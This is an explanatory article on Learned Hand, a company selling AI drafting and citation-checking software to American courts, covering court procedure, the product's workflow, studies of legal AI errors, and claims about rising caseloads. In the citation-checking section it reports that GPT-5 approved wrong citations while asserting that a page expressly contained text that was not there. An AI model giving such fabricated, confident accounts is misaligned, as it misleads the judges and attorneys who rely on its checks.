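# Learned Hand, the company selling an AI law clerk to American courts

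## The company, its founder and the court work it assists

Learned Hand is an American company that sells artificial intelligence software to courts. Shlomo Klapper, a lawyer, founded it in 2024. The software reads the papers in a case, looks up the law, and drafts memos and orders that a judge's staff would otherwise write from scratch. The company sells only to courts, while most legal software goes to law firms. It describes itself as the one AI company "built exclusively for the judiciary".

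The company drew wide attention on March 18, 2026, when it announced that some judges of the Los Angeles County Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States, would try its software. The court has nearly 600 judges and commissioners, and people file about 1.2 million cases there each year. That is roughly 2,000 new cases for each judge or commissioner, though some kinds of case take far more work than others. *Learned Hand founder Shlomo Klapper on AI's role in the judge's chambers* (Daily Journal, 2026) called the project a first for the court.

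The Los Angeles trial had begun the month before with about six civil judges, around one in a hundred of the court's judicial officers, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). Los Angeles was not the first client, as Learned Hand (2025) had announced a contract with the Michigan Supreme Court the previous August. But a state supreme court chooses most of its cases and decides relatively few, while a trial court has to deal with whatever people file, so a trial court is probably where software could save judges the most time.

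### How a civil motion reaches a ruling

Much of a judge's work in a civil case is ruling on motions. A motion is a party's written request for the court to rule on a particular point, such as whether to dismiss a claim or order the other side to hand over documents. Few civil cases reach trial, so for many people the ruling on a motion is the most important decision in their case.

Suppose a shopper slips on a wet supermarket floor in Los Angeles and sues the store. The store asks for summary judgment, a ruling that decides a claim without trial because no material fact is in real dispute. It argues that its staff had no chance to find the spill and mop it up. The store also files its evidence (witness statements, testimony that lawyers took before trial, perhaps camera footage) and a numbered list of the facts it considers undisputed, each with a reference to the supporting evidence. The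 shopper's lawyer then files an opposition, responding to the list line by line and adding more evidence, and the store may file a reply.

California's Code of Civil Procedure requires parties to file an ordinary motion at least 16 court days before the hearing, the opposition at least nine and the reply at least five. The court may therefore have all the papers for only about a week before the hearing. Summary judgment motions follow a longer schedule, with 81 days' notice.

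During that time the file often goes to a research attorney, a lawyer the court employs to read filings, do research and write memos or drafts for a judge. Other courts call this person a law clerk or staff attorney. In the supermarket case, the research attorney would check whether page 41 of the manager's testimony supports fact number 12. They would also look up the cases each side cites, to see whether they are still good law and whether the lawyers have described them fairly, and search for cases neither side mentioned. The research attorney then writes a bench memo, an internal memo that sets out the facts, arguments and law of the motion for the judge and usually recommends an outcome.

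Judges have long relied on other people's summaries and drafts. Rob Oftring Jr., the Los Angeles court's chief spokesman, said in a statement in Briefly's *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* that research attorneys and law clerks already summarize, research, analyze and help to draft, and that the judge still decides independently. That's a fair description of how courts work, but it doesn't settle whether software can take over part of the job on the same terms, since a judge can ask a research attorney why they left something out and can learn over the years how far to trust them.

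Many California judges next issue a tentative ruling, a provisional decision released before the hearing that the judge may later change. Under one procedure in the state's court rules, the judge makes it available by 3 p.m. on the court day before the hearing. If neither side gives notice by 4 p.m. that it wants to argue, and the judge hasn't asked for argument, the tentative ruling becomes the ruling. Other courtrooms don't require notice, but lawyers there can still "submit on the tentative", or accept it without argument.

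If there is a hearing, the side that is losing under the tentative ruling tries to change the judge's mind. The judge can then adopt the ruling, revise it, or take the matter "under submission" to think longer. Under the California constitution, judges can't receive their salary while a matter remains undecided 90 days after submission. Finally, the judge issues the order, the written ruling that has legal force. If the supermarket wins on every claim, the case ends there unless the shopper appeals.

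### Where the software comes in

Courts use Learned Hand's software mostly between the filing of the papers and the hearing. Court staff upload the case materials, and the company says the software then organizes the record, researches and analyzes the law, writes a draft and checks the citations. David Slayton, the Los Angeles court's executive officer, described a slightly narrower use. He told the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters that six judges and their research attorneys were mainly using the tool to research, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings. The interview appears in LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*.

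Riverside County's court, the other known California client, has its attorneys use the software for research memos but not for tentative rulings. A judge still has to turn a memo into a decision, whereas a draft tentative ruling is already in the form the parties will read. The Los Angeles court requires its judges to review and edit these drafts before adopting them, according to Briefly. Slayton said in the March announcement that generative AI would not make judicial decisions.

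The software handles different motions differently. Legaltech Hub's *Learned Hand AI*, an entry in a directory of legal software, lists four types:

- summary judgment
- motions to compel, which ask the court to make the other side produce evidence or answer questions
- demurrers, which argue that a complaint fails as a matter of law even if everything in it is true
- preliminary approval of class action settlements, where a judge takes a first look at a deal that would bind many people who aren't in the courtroom

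The directory groups these as "dispositive" motions, meaning ones that can end a case or a claim. The label is loose, because a case normally continues after a motion to compel. Sorting the work by type is still useful, because a tool could be good at one type and poor at another. On a demurrer, the judge takes the facts in the complaint as true, so there's little evidence to read and the dispute is about law. On summary judgment, someone has to go through the evidence fact by fact, and the file can run to thousands of pages.

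Klapper calls the product a "reasoning engine" for judges, according to the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi, who interviewed Klapper for the podcast LawNext. The company's older slogan, which it also uses in National Law Review's *Learned Hand*, is "a law clerk for law clerks". That slogan is closer to what the two California courts describe, since research attorneys do much of the work involved.

The software runs on a combination of language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, LAist reported. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. This training produces fluent writing, but it doesn't guarantee that a source supports each sentence. Models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are statements, quotations or citations presented as real that have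 no basis in any source.

The researcher Damien Charlotin has documented hundreds of cases in which lawyers, litigants or judges made mistakes with AI, including nearly 90 in state and federal courts in California since August 2024. One Los Angeles lawyer had to pay a $10,000 fine for citing cases that don't exist. Most of the people in Charlotin's collection are lawyers or litigants representing themselves, but the US Senate has also looked into federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey over AI-drafted decisions with serious factual errors.

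An invented case is fairly easy to catch, because a search for it turns up nothing. A real case cited for something the court never held is harder to catch, because someone has to read it. Such reading is a large part of a research attorney's work, so the time the software saves depends on how much of it a careful person still has to repeat.

### Shlomo Klapper

Klapper has been a law clerk himself, though in a different kind of court. Stanford Law School's *Shlomo Klapper*, a conference biography, lists a clerkship with Judge Steven Menashi of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which hears federal appeals from New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Klapper also litigated commercial disputes at the law firm Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan and worked as a deployment strategist at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to businesses and governments. A deployment strategist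 works with customers to fit the software to their problems, which is useful experience for selling to courts.

Before law school, Klapper worked at Palantir and as a speechwriter for Israel's ambassador to the United Nations, according to the Cicero Institute's *Shlomo Klapper*, an older biography from when he was a student in Yale Law School's class of 2020. He had also worked as a researcher in Dan Ariely's lab at Duke University. Ariely is a behavioral scientist whose best-known experiments include some on anchoring, the influence of a first figure or conclusion on a person's later judgment. Critics of AI drafts now worry that the drafts will anchor judges in this way, although neither biography connects Klapper's research to anchoring.

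A clerk on an appeals court reads briefs, researches the law and helps to draft opinions, which overlaps with a research attorney's work. But an appeals court reviews a case after the trial court has finished with it, when the record is mostly fixed. Neither biography mentions a job in a state trial court, where the Los Angeles judges work. Colleagues may have that experience. The company's profile in the National Law Review credits "former clerks and judges" with creating the software, and Legaltech Hub mentions former law clerks and staff attorneys on the team. Neither source names them, so it's hard to tell how much trial court experience went into the product.

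Klapper was interested in what computers could do for judges well before starting the company. Klapper's law school article, *(Mis)judging Ordinary Meaning* (2019), defended corpus linguistics, which means searching a very large collection of texts to see how people use a word. Some judges interpret a statute by asking what its words would mean to an ordinary reader, and supporters of the method hoped it would answer this more impartially than a dictionary or the judge's own intuition.

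The main objection is what the article calls the frequency fallacy. An unusual meaning of a word can appear often in a collection of texts while an ordinary meaning never appears, so counting uses doesn't measure meaning. Klapper agreed but argued that the fault lay in how people searched.

One of the article's examples is *Yates v. United States*, a Supreme Court case about a fisherman who got rid of undersized fish after an inspection. Prosecutors relied on a law against destroying a "tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. One way to use the corpus is to search for "tangible object" and see whether anyone applies the phrase to a fish. Probably almost nobody does, but this proves little, since people rarely have reason to describe a fish that way. Klapper preferred to hold the facts constant, identify the features that matter, and see which words people do and don't use for similar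 situations. The article concluded that this method, done properly, could approximate how an ordinary person would read the law.

The article came out almost three years before ChatGPT and isn't about drafting rulings, so it has only limited relevance to the product. Klapper argued that machine searches of huge amounts of text could help judges, as long as they understood what the results couldn't tell them. A language model also learns from patterns in how people use words, and a common pattern isn't necessarily a correct statement of law.

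### The name and the money

The company takes its name from Billings Learned Hand (1872–1961), a federal judge in New York whom lawyers often rank among the greatest American judges never to sit on the Supreme Court. Hand spent decades on the Second Circuit, where Klapper later clerked.

Learned Hand's finances are not public. SignalBase, a website that collects news of funding rounds, reports that the company raised $100,000, but it gives no investor, date or filing, and the rest of its report reads like marketing copy. The figure could be right, but there's no good reason to rely on it. A statement from an investor would be much better evidence, as would the short notice that American startups normally file with the Securities and Exchange Commission when they sell shares privately. The company has not announced who owns it or how many people work there. LAist has reported the value of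 one of its contracts, with the Los Angeles court, as roughly $314,000, about three times the investment that SignalBase reports.

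## How the software turns a case file into a draft ruling

This section uses an invented example, the supermarket's motion for summary judgment, to show how the product works. In the example, the shopper fell at 3:10 p.m. The store's manager testified that staff sweep every aisle each half hour, but the sweep log has entries for 2:00 and 2:30 and none for 3:00. The steps described here come from public statements by the company, a software directory and a few court officials.

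### From the upload to the Word document

A research attorney first uploads the papers or syncs them from the court's case management system, which stores its filings and calendar. According to Legaltech Hub, the software then extracts the relevant facts, identifies the disputed issues and organizes both sides' arguments. Here the facts would include the time of the fall, the log entries and the manager's testimony. The main issue would be how long the liquid had been on the floor, because when a store's staff didn't cause a spill, the store is generally liable in California only if they knew about it or should have found it.

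A mistake at this stage carries through to the draft ruling. If the software overlooks the missing 3:00 entry, the draft will probably leave it out too, and the store's argument will look stronger than it is.

The legal analysis comes next and, according to Legaltech Hub, follows the standard for that type of motion in that jurisdiction. The choice of standard can decide a case. In federal court, a defendant can often win summary judgment by pointing out that the plaintiff has no evidence on an essential point. A California defendant must also present evidence that the plaintiff doesn't have the necessary proof and can't reasonably get it. If the supermarket hasn't done that, the shopper doesn't need to respond with any evidence, so a draft that applied the federal rule could end the shopper's case by mistake.

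The software then writes a first draft of a research memo, a proposed order or an analysis of particular issues. It can use samples of a judge's own writing to help structure the arguments and the ruling, according to KFI AM 640, which cited the Los Angeles Times. The station didn't explain how this works, but one simple method is to include a few of the judge's past rulings in the model's instructions. Imitating the judge's style should save editing time, but it could also make errors harder for the judge to notice because the draft would sound familiar.

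Finally, the research attorney reviews the draft. Selecting a sentence about the missing log entry, for example, should bring up the page of the log it is based on. Klapper points to these links when answering doubts about the product, telling the Times that "you can actually verify it yourself". The attorney can also ask follow-up questions, edit the text in the software or export it to Word.

Judge Lawrence Riff, who supervises the Los Angeles court's civil division, confirmed parts of this account on a podcast. Daily Journal's *Not if, but when* (2026) summarizes him as saying that the tool links every citation to its source and flags invented or overstated case law. Riff works for a customer, not the seller, but he was describing the tool rather than reporting a test of it.

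In Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026), Riff also denied that judges are using generative AI to draft orders. That's hard to reconcile with Slayton's statement that the tool helps draft tentative rulings, unless Riff meant only final orders.

| Feature | Who describes it |
|---|---|
| Legal research, summaries of motions, help with drafts | The company; Slayton, to CalMatters |
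| Links from citations to their sources | The company; Riff, in the Daily Journal |
| Flags on invented or overstated case law | Legaltech Hub; Riff, in the Daily Journal |
| Analysis fitted to the type of motion | The company; Legaltech Hub |
| Analysis fitted to the jurisdiction and local rules | Legaltech Hub |
| Sync with case management, extraction of facts, export to Word | Legaltech Hub |
| Imitation of a judge's writing | KFI AM 640, relaying the Los Angeles Times |
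| Closed universe | The company only |
| Deep Verify's check of every sentence | The company only |

Nothing in the directory entry suggests that anyone at Legaltech Hub tested the product, so the features listed only there are probably also based on the company's own claims.

### Several models and a closed universe

Learned Hand builds its product around language models it buys from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CalMatters, which reported the three suppliers, didn't say which supplier's model does which job or which versions the company uses. In its March 2026 announcement, Learned Hand mentions "dedicated workflows" for major types of motion and several verification passes. This suggests a chain of small tasks, each handled by a model with a single function, such as extracting facts or checking a citation.

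A chain like this is easier to test than one long request, because someone can compare the extracted facts with the record before the software writes any analysis. The company can also replace the model at one step without rebuilding everything. But mistakes in early steps carry over into later ones, as with the sweep log.

The workflows also mean that users mostly point and click. The quality of an ordinary chatbot's answer depends partly on how well the user phrases the request. In Learned Hand's product, the attorney uploads the papers and receives a structured analysis, so two attorneys with the same motion should get similar results even if one has never written a prompt. But this means the company writes most of the instructions, and a judge may never see them.

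The company's main defense against invented cases is what Klapper calls a closed universe. In Learned Hand's announcement of its Michigan contract, Klapper said the platform "draws exclusively from verified legal authorities and court-specific guidance". Products of this kind usually search a collection of legal texts, pass the most relevant passages to a language model and tell it to write from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The company didn't name the collection there or say who verifies it.

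Letting a model cite cases from memory is risky. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) tested 21 language models on finding or completing citations without any sources, and all scored below 7 out of 100. On the tasks that depended most on recalling cases, 20 of the 21 gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time.

Newer models haven't reliably stopped producing false citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked the citations. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These rates cover only cases that didn't exist or whose names didn't match their references, not real cases that the models misdescribed.

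Supplying sources helps a lot, but a model can still depart from them. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined two search methods with four language models to test eight systems that answer legal questions from retrieved text. They asked 317 questions about the European Union's data protection law and a civil code in French, broke each answer into claims, and compared the claims with an expert-approved answer.

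The best system used GPT-5 and a keyword search. On the data protection questions, 20.1% of its answers contained at least one claim that the expert-approved answer didn't support. With GPT-5 and a different search method, the figure rose to 36.2%. A court evaluating a closed-universe system therefore needs to know how the software searches its documents, as well as which model writes the answers.

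Das and colleagues also wrote 142 new questions with legal experts. The systems did badly when a question contained a false premise that they should have rejected. This is a worrying weakness in a tool for judges, because a lawyer may build a brief on a false premise and want the court to accept it.

### What Deep Verify checks

Deep Verify is the company's name for its check of every sentence in a draft order against the source it cites. Legaltech Hub doesn't use the name, but it describes citation checking as three tests:

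1. The cited case exists.
2. The pinpoint reference, meaning the page where the supporting passage should appear, is right.
3. The case's actual holding supports the proposition in the draft.

Suppose the draft says that if a store didn't inspect its floor within a reasonable time, a jury may infer that a spill was there long enough for staff to find it. The draft cites *Ortega v. Kmart*, a 2001 California Supreme Court decision about a customer who slipped on milk. The software would confirm that the case is real, open the cited page and compare what the court held with the sentence in the draft, which *Ortega* does support.

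The software runs the same tests on the citations in the parties' filings. Klapper described this to Ambrogi as flagging when lawyers bend the truth. It may be the most useful part of the product, because opposing lawyers don't always catch a false citation. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, one side cited invented cases. The opposing lawyers didn't alert the court and apparently learned of the problem only when the court raised it.

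Checking a citation's page and holding is much harder than checking whether the case exists. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from federal court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them, either swapping in a different case or changing only the page number. Verma then tested whether fourteen configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could identify whether the cited text supported the claim. Learned Hand uses models from the same three companies, but Verma didn't test its product.

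The models caught 93–100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% of the errors in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. They tended to approve a page because it was on the right topic, without confirming that it supported the particular claim.

Verma changed one citation, for a quotation about reading statements in context, so that it pointed to a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 approved the citation and supplied a supporting sentence that wasn't on the page. In roughly two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed, GPT-5 wrote that the page expressly contained something it didn't. A research attorney who reads only the software's explanation could easily believe it, so the link to the source is useful only if somebody opens it and reads the page.

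A plain text search could catch some of these errors. Most of the wrong-page examples included a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the page. Deep Verify may already include such a search, though the company's announcements don't mention one.

False alarms are the other difficulty. In court opinions, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 59.8% of the citations to the wrong page and flagged 13.1% of the correct ones. Suppose a draft has 100 citations and two point to the wrong page. At those rates, the software would flag about one of the two errors and about 13 correct citations. The attorney would check about 14 citations to find one error, and the other would remain in the draft.

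With stricter instructions, the models caught more errors but also flagged more correct citations. GPT-5.4's catch rate rose to 73.2%, and the share of correct citations it flagged rose to 19.5%. Verma's figures may slightly understate the models' accuracy, because some pages counted as wrong may have supported the claim. Legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with the intended answers only 84–88% of the time. More recent models may also do better, though in Verma's test the more capable model in a family wasn't always the better checker.

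Liu and colleagues tested models in a setup closer to a finished product, letting them search legal databases and the web before deciding. They planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs and added some false case descriptions written by language models. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, including 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Fewer than half of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Opus 4.8, was right about 76.1% of the passages it flagged but found only 62.8% of the errors.

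The software had trouble with page numbers partly because free databases often lack the official ones, so a court with a commercial database should get better results. In the same test, the software also found more than ten genuine citation mistakes that lawyers hadn't noticed in briefs they filed from 2012 to 2021.

Even a low error rate per statement adds up over a whole draft. In another invented example, a draft makes 40 statements with citations, each with a 1% chance of containing an undetected error. If the errors are independent, the chance that the draft contains at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. A company could therefore truthfully advertise 99% accuracy per statement while about a third of its drafts contained an error. If the chance per statement were 0.1%, about 4% of drafts would contain one.

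The results from Das and colleagues follow this pattern closely. Only 1.5% of their best system's claims on the data protection questions were unsupported, but its answers averaged about 18 claims. The same formula predicts an error in about 24% of answers, and the actual figure was 20.1%. The difference is probably because errors cluster, as about half of the affected answers had more than one.

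### What a citation check can miss

A draft can pass all of Deep Verify's tests and still be wrong. Suppose the shopper has no lawyer and doesn't know about *Ortega*. The store's brief cites only cases that stores won, and the software's search doesn't find *Ortega* either. The draft then recommends judgment for the store because the shopper can't prove when the liquid spilled. Every case it cites exists, every page number is correct, and every holding supports the sentence that cites it. But the draft omits *Ortega*, under which the gap in the sweep log might have sent the case to a jury.

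Checking a draft's citations can't reveal a relevant case that the draft leaves out. To find one, the software would need to search for authority that contradicts its draft. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests of legal AI should cover omitted authority for this reason. It also argues that a real citation must fit the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. For example, a decision about how much evidence is needed to support a jury's verdict may not answer what a plaintiff must show before trial.

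Legaltech Hub's list of tests doesn't include checking whether a later court has overruled the cited case, either. Learned Hand may handle this through its choice of "verified" authorities. Research attorneys routinely make this check, so a court would want to know whether the software does too before relying on it.

A summary can also be accurate but one-sided. Suppose the manager testified on page 41 that staff sweep every half hour, and on page 45 that they often skip a sweep when the store is busy. A draft that cites only page 41 is accurate and links to the right passage, so the attorney will discover the omission only by reading on. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) assumes that AI summaries will contain errors, and focuses on showing reviewers what a summary left out as well as what it can't support. That's a better approach for testimony than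 checking only the sentences in the draft.

The hardest error to catch automatically is a wrong assessment of the evidence. On summary judgment, the judge is supposed to decide whether a reasonable jury could side with the shopper, not which side is more believable. A draft might describe the half-hourly sweeps and the log correctly, then conclude that the store obviously took reasonable care. No page in the record can confirm that conclusion, because it is a judgment about what the sourced facts together show.

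An experiment in Poland gives some reason for concern, though it used models from 2025 or earlier. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for the country's National Board of Appeal, including a judgment-writing task. The models could search many precedents, while the human candidates had to rely on memory. The examining committee praised the models' style and language, but no model produced a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and based on the right legal provisions.

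Learned Hand's product may do considerably better, because drafting within a fixed workflow for one type of motion is easier than writing a free-standing exam judgment. The gap between style and substance still matters for a tool that imitates a judge's writing, and a polished draft may worsen the anchoring that critics fear.

### Independent tests of legal research AI

Outside researchers have tested several products that do part of what Learned Hand offers. The most relevant test of commercial products is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which compared three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. Law firms supplied 200 questions about American law, with model answers. The lawyers could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

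The legal products scored 78–81% for accuracy on the questions they answered, and ChatGPT scored 80%. On the overall score, which also counted the quality of sources and presentation, the AI products got 74–78% and the lawyers got 69%. The lawyers may have lost some points for writing shorter answers. They did better than the AI products on four of the ten question types, especially where the answer depended on context or judgment.

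The specialized products cited better sources than ChatGPT, scoring six points higher on that measure, which supports Learned Hand's use of a controlled collection of law. But ChatGPT did better on questions that needed the most recent information, because it could search the web. Learned Hand's collection therefore needs constant updating, or the software will miss recent decisions.

The test probably made the field look somewhat better than it was. Vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication, and Vals AI had a customer relationship with at least one of them. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Learned Hand wasn't included either. The questions were short and came without a case file, so the results don't show how well a product reads thousands of pages of evidence.

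Articles about legal AI often quote an older figure. In 2024 tests, Stanford researchers found that research tools from LexisNexis and from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, hallucinated more than 17% of the time. The products have changed since, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest. *VLAIR* collected its answers in July 2025, so it's getting old as well.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) found the same problem across the research on legal AI. The products change faster than independent studies appear, and each study covers only certain tools and tasks. An accuracy score for research questions, the share of planted errors caught and a count of unsupported claims measure different things, so averaging them wouldn't produce an error rate for Learned Hand.

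The company could supply that rate itself. It says it tests for accuracy and bias, but CalMatters reported in May 2026 that it had not published any results. There was still no sign of published results by early December 2026. During a pilot, Michigan Supreme Court staff compared the software's output with the court's own work from past cases, but the company's announcement gave no figures.

Useful results would give the error rate for each type of motion, count omissions as well as mistakes, and show how many errors remained after Deep Verify. The company would also need to say who did the scoring. A court could do some of this itself by running the software on old motions and having research attorneys grade the drafts without seeing the original rulings.

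*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) proposes a more general solution: a secure testing environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could try the leading models themselves. They would learn a lot about the models Learned Hand buys, but the company's searches, instructions and checks would still need a separate test.

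## What the company tells courts, and how its claims hold up

Learned Hand presents its software mainly as a way to save judges time. In interviews with the technology news site Decrypt, with Ambrogi and with CalMatters, Klapper has argued that caseloads are rising while courts get no new staff. Klapper says AI makes it cheaper to sue, so filings will multiply, with software writing for both sides until it's "bots versus bots". Courts can't hire quickly enough to cope, in Klapper's view. The only solution, Klapper told CalMatters, "is to give every single judge and staff attorney their own AI clerk".

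Parts of this are well supported. More Americans are suing without a lawyer, and each of their cases now involves more paperwork. But total filings haven't multiplied, and the fastest growth in state courts is in cases where judges rarely need a bench memo.

### How fast caseloads are growing

California's trial courts received over 5.3 million cases in fiscal year 2024–25, according to the Judicial Council of California's *2026 Court Statistics Report* (2026). That is about half the total of 15 years earlier, which a 2010 bulletin listed in California Courts' *Past reports* put at over 10 million.

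The comparison is rough because most of these cases are minor. Infractions, which are mainly traffic tickets, made up 3.1 million of the recent total, and a drop in tickets probably explains much of the fall. Civil cases worth more than $35,000, where a judge is most likely to face a long summary judgment motion, numbered 299,534, about 6% of the total. Filings of these cases grew by more than 7% in a year, which supports Klapper. But because so many cases are minor, the Los Angeles court's total of 1.2 million cases a year, given in Learned Hand's announcement, is a poor guide to how many motions need a research attorney.

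Civil filings in federal courts have grown little since 2016. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, 303,563 civil cases were filed in the 2025 fiscal year, 4.4% more than in 2024 but only 4.0% more than in 2016. Pending civil cases fell by 19.3% in a year, though mass product claims, where thousands of cases can open or close together, probably explain much of that.

State courts matter more here, since all of Learned Hand's known customers are state courts. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that collects their statistics, has preliminary figures for 2025 from about 20 states. Its *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025* reports that civil filings rose and clearance rates fell. A clearance rate is the number of cases a court closes as a share of the number it opens, so a falling rate can mean a backlog is building.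 These figures are probably the best evidence for the first step in Klapper's argument.

But contract and small claims cases account for nearly all of the growth. Contract filings in the reporting states rose from about 762,000 in 2021 to more than 1.3 million in 2025, and much of the increase seems to come from companies collecting debts. Many people sued over a debt never respond, and the court then enters judgment against them without a contested motion. A tool that analyzes summary judgment papers doesn't help much with those cases. NCSC suggests that courts may need online filing, automated case processing and help for people without lawyers.

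### Cheaper lawsuits and the Jevons paradox

Klapper's prediction that filings will multiply relies on the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that using coal more efficiently led Britain to burn more of it, because people found new uses for cheap steam power. *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* (Chang, 2026) argues that AI will likewise expand legal work. Klapper, as Ambrogi summarizes him, expects demand for legal services to explode as they get cheaper.

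Greater efficiency doesn't always have this effect. Suppose lawyers spend 10 hours drafting each of 1,000 complaints, and AI cuts the time to five hours each. Total drafting time rises only if the number of complaints more than doubles. If the number grows to 1,500, lawyers spend 7,500 hours instead of 10,000.

The court, however, still spends as long on each complaint as before, so it has 50% more work if it receives 1,500 complaints instead of 1,000. Klapper's argument therefore doesn't depend on the Jevons paradox, because even a modest increase in filings would strain a court that was already busy.

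The paradox could also apply to Learned Hand's product. Long waits put some people off suing. If AI clerks helped courts rule faster, more people might file, and their cases would use up part of the time saved. This could be good for people with strong claims, but the software would shrink a backlog less than the hours saved would suggest.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

The best evidence on whether AI is bringing people to court comes from federal cases, because federal records show who has a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and organized mass litigation. People representing themselves (pro se litigants) were involved in about 11% of cases for nearly two decades. That share rose to 14.5% in fiscal year 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. Filings by people with lawyers stayed about level, which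 suggests many of the new cases would not otherwise have reached a court.

The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, and barely appeared in patent and securities cases. This is roughly what one would expect if AI were responsible, since writing a clear complaint is a large part of the work in a consumer case and a small part in a patent case. Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints through software that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

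AI can make a case possible when no lawyer will take it. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, believed that four universities had rejected his son because of his race. He approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations but found no one to take the case. He and his son then used AI to write and file the complaints themselves, according to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. They have since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits.

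The overall rise may have other causes. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that filings began to climb in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debt grew. It adds that federal agencies pulled back from consumer and civil rights enforcement in 2025, the year of the largest jump, leaving people to bring their own cases. It also questions whether AI detectors work reliably on legal writing.

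The objection about detectors is the weakest of these. The filing counts don't depend on a detector, and one false alarm in 800 older complaints is a good result on the relevant kind of text. The economy is a more serious rival explanation, because self-represented filings also rose around the 2008 recession. Georgetown Law puts that rise at 42% between 2008 and 2012, while Law360 Pulse, using official statistics, puts it at nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. Even a 42% rise is well below the recent increase, which took filings to 79% above their long-run average.

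The retreat in federal enforcement is harder to rule out as a cause, because it happened just as AI tools were improving and spreading. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. Jason Tashea of NCSC told Law360 Pulse that nobody has yet shown that AI produces lawsuits that wouldn't otherwise exist. AI probably explains a large part of the rise, but its share is unknown.

Even if AI caused the whole increase, total filings have grown far less than Klapper's argument implies. Cohen-Sasson (2026) found in *The New Pro Se* that federal courts received only 2.9% more civil cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release than before it. Shah and Levy's figure is higher, at 14.4%, partly because they compare the busiest recent year with the earlier average. If the number of self-represented cases doubled again from its 2025 level and nothing else changed, total filings would rise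 by about 17%.

The number of cases understates the extra work, however. Shah and Levy also counted docket entries, which include filings, orders and scheduling notices. In its first 180 days, a self-represented case produced 16.9 entries on average before AI and 23.3 by the spring of 2025. Because there were also more cases, the total of these entries per court rose by 158%. An entry can be a one-line notice or a 40-page motion, so the count is only a rough measure of a judge's workload, but it supports Klapper's argument much better than the filing totals do.

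Federal courts seem to have coped so far. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases were ending about as quickly as before the pandemic. Many of these cases end early. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, judges dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that looked AI-written and 53.6% of the others. Of the AI-flagged cases, 47.8% ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39% of the rest, according to Law360 Pulse.

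A judge still has to read a weak complaint before dismissing it, and AI makes it easy to write a long one. So a lot of the new work is probably early screening, which in California often means ruling on a demurrer. Learned Hand's software handles demurrers, so it could be useful. But in these cases one side has no lawyer to notice if a draft leaves out an important precedent.

All of this evidence is federal. Shah and Levy expect the effect to be larger in state courts, where fees are usually lower and the rules simpler. That's plausible, but the available state figures don't yet show it. A June 2025 NCSC study of AI and court filings, which the Center for Justice & Democracy quotes, found increases in contract cases but not in real estate, tort or other civil cases. Many plaintiffs in those contract cases are businesses with lawyers, and they can use AI to file in bulk too.

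### The Fisher Phillips figure

Decrypt's article supports Klapper's argument with a statistic from Fisher Phillips, a law firm that defends employers. According to the firm's article *The ChatGPT Plaintiff* (2026), self-represented employment lawsuits across the country rose 49%, "from 4,100 to 6,400 last year". But that is a 56% increase. The mistake is in the firm's article, so Decrypt didn't introduce it.

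Rounding can't explain the difference. If the firm rounded to the nearest hundred, the smallest possible increase would be from 4,149 to 6,350, which is still 53%. Fisher Phillips' *The ChatGPT Plaintiff Is Becoming a PEO Problem* gives the same figures and adds that employment lawsuits filed by attorneys grew by only 15%.

Fisher Phillips also doesn't list the courts it counted or explain how it identified the cases, describing the data only as "compiled by our firm". Baker Donelson's *The Rise of AI Assisted Pro Se Employment Litigation* reports a separate count by Lex Machina, a legal analytics service owned by LexisNexis. Lex Machina found 4,388 self-represented employment cases in federal courts in 2025, up from 2,052 in 2021, an increase of about 21% a year. Fisher Phillips' higher total might include some state courts, but covering all of them would take a much larger effort than its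 article describes.

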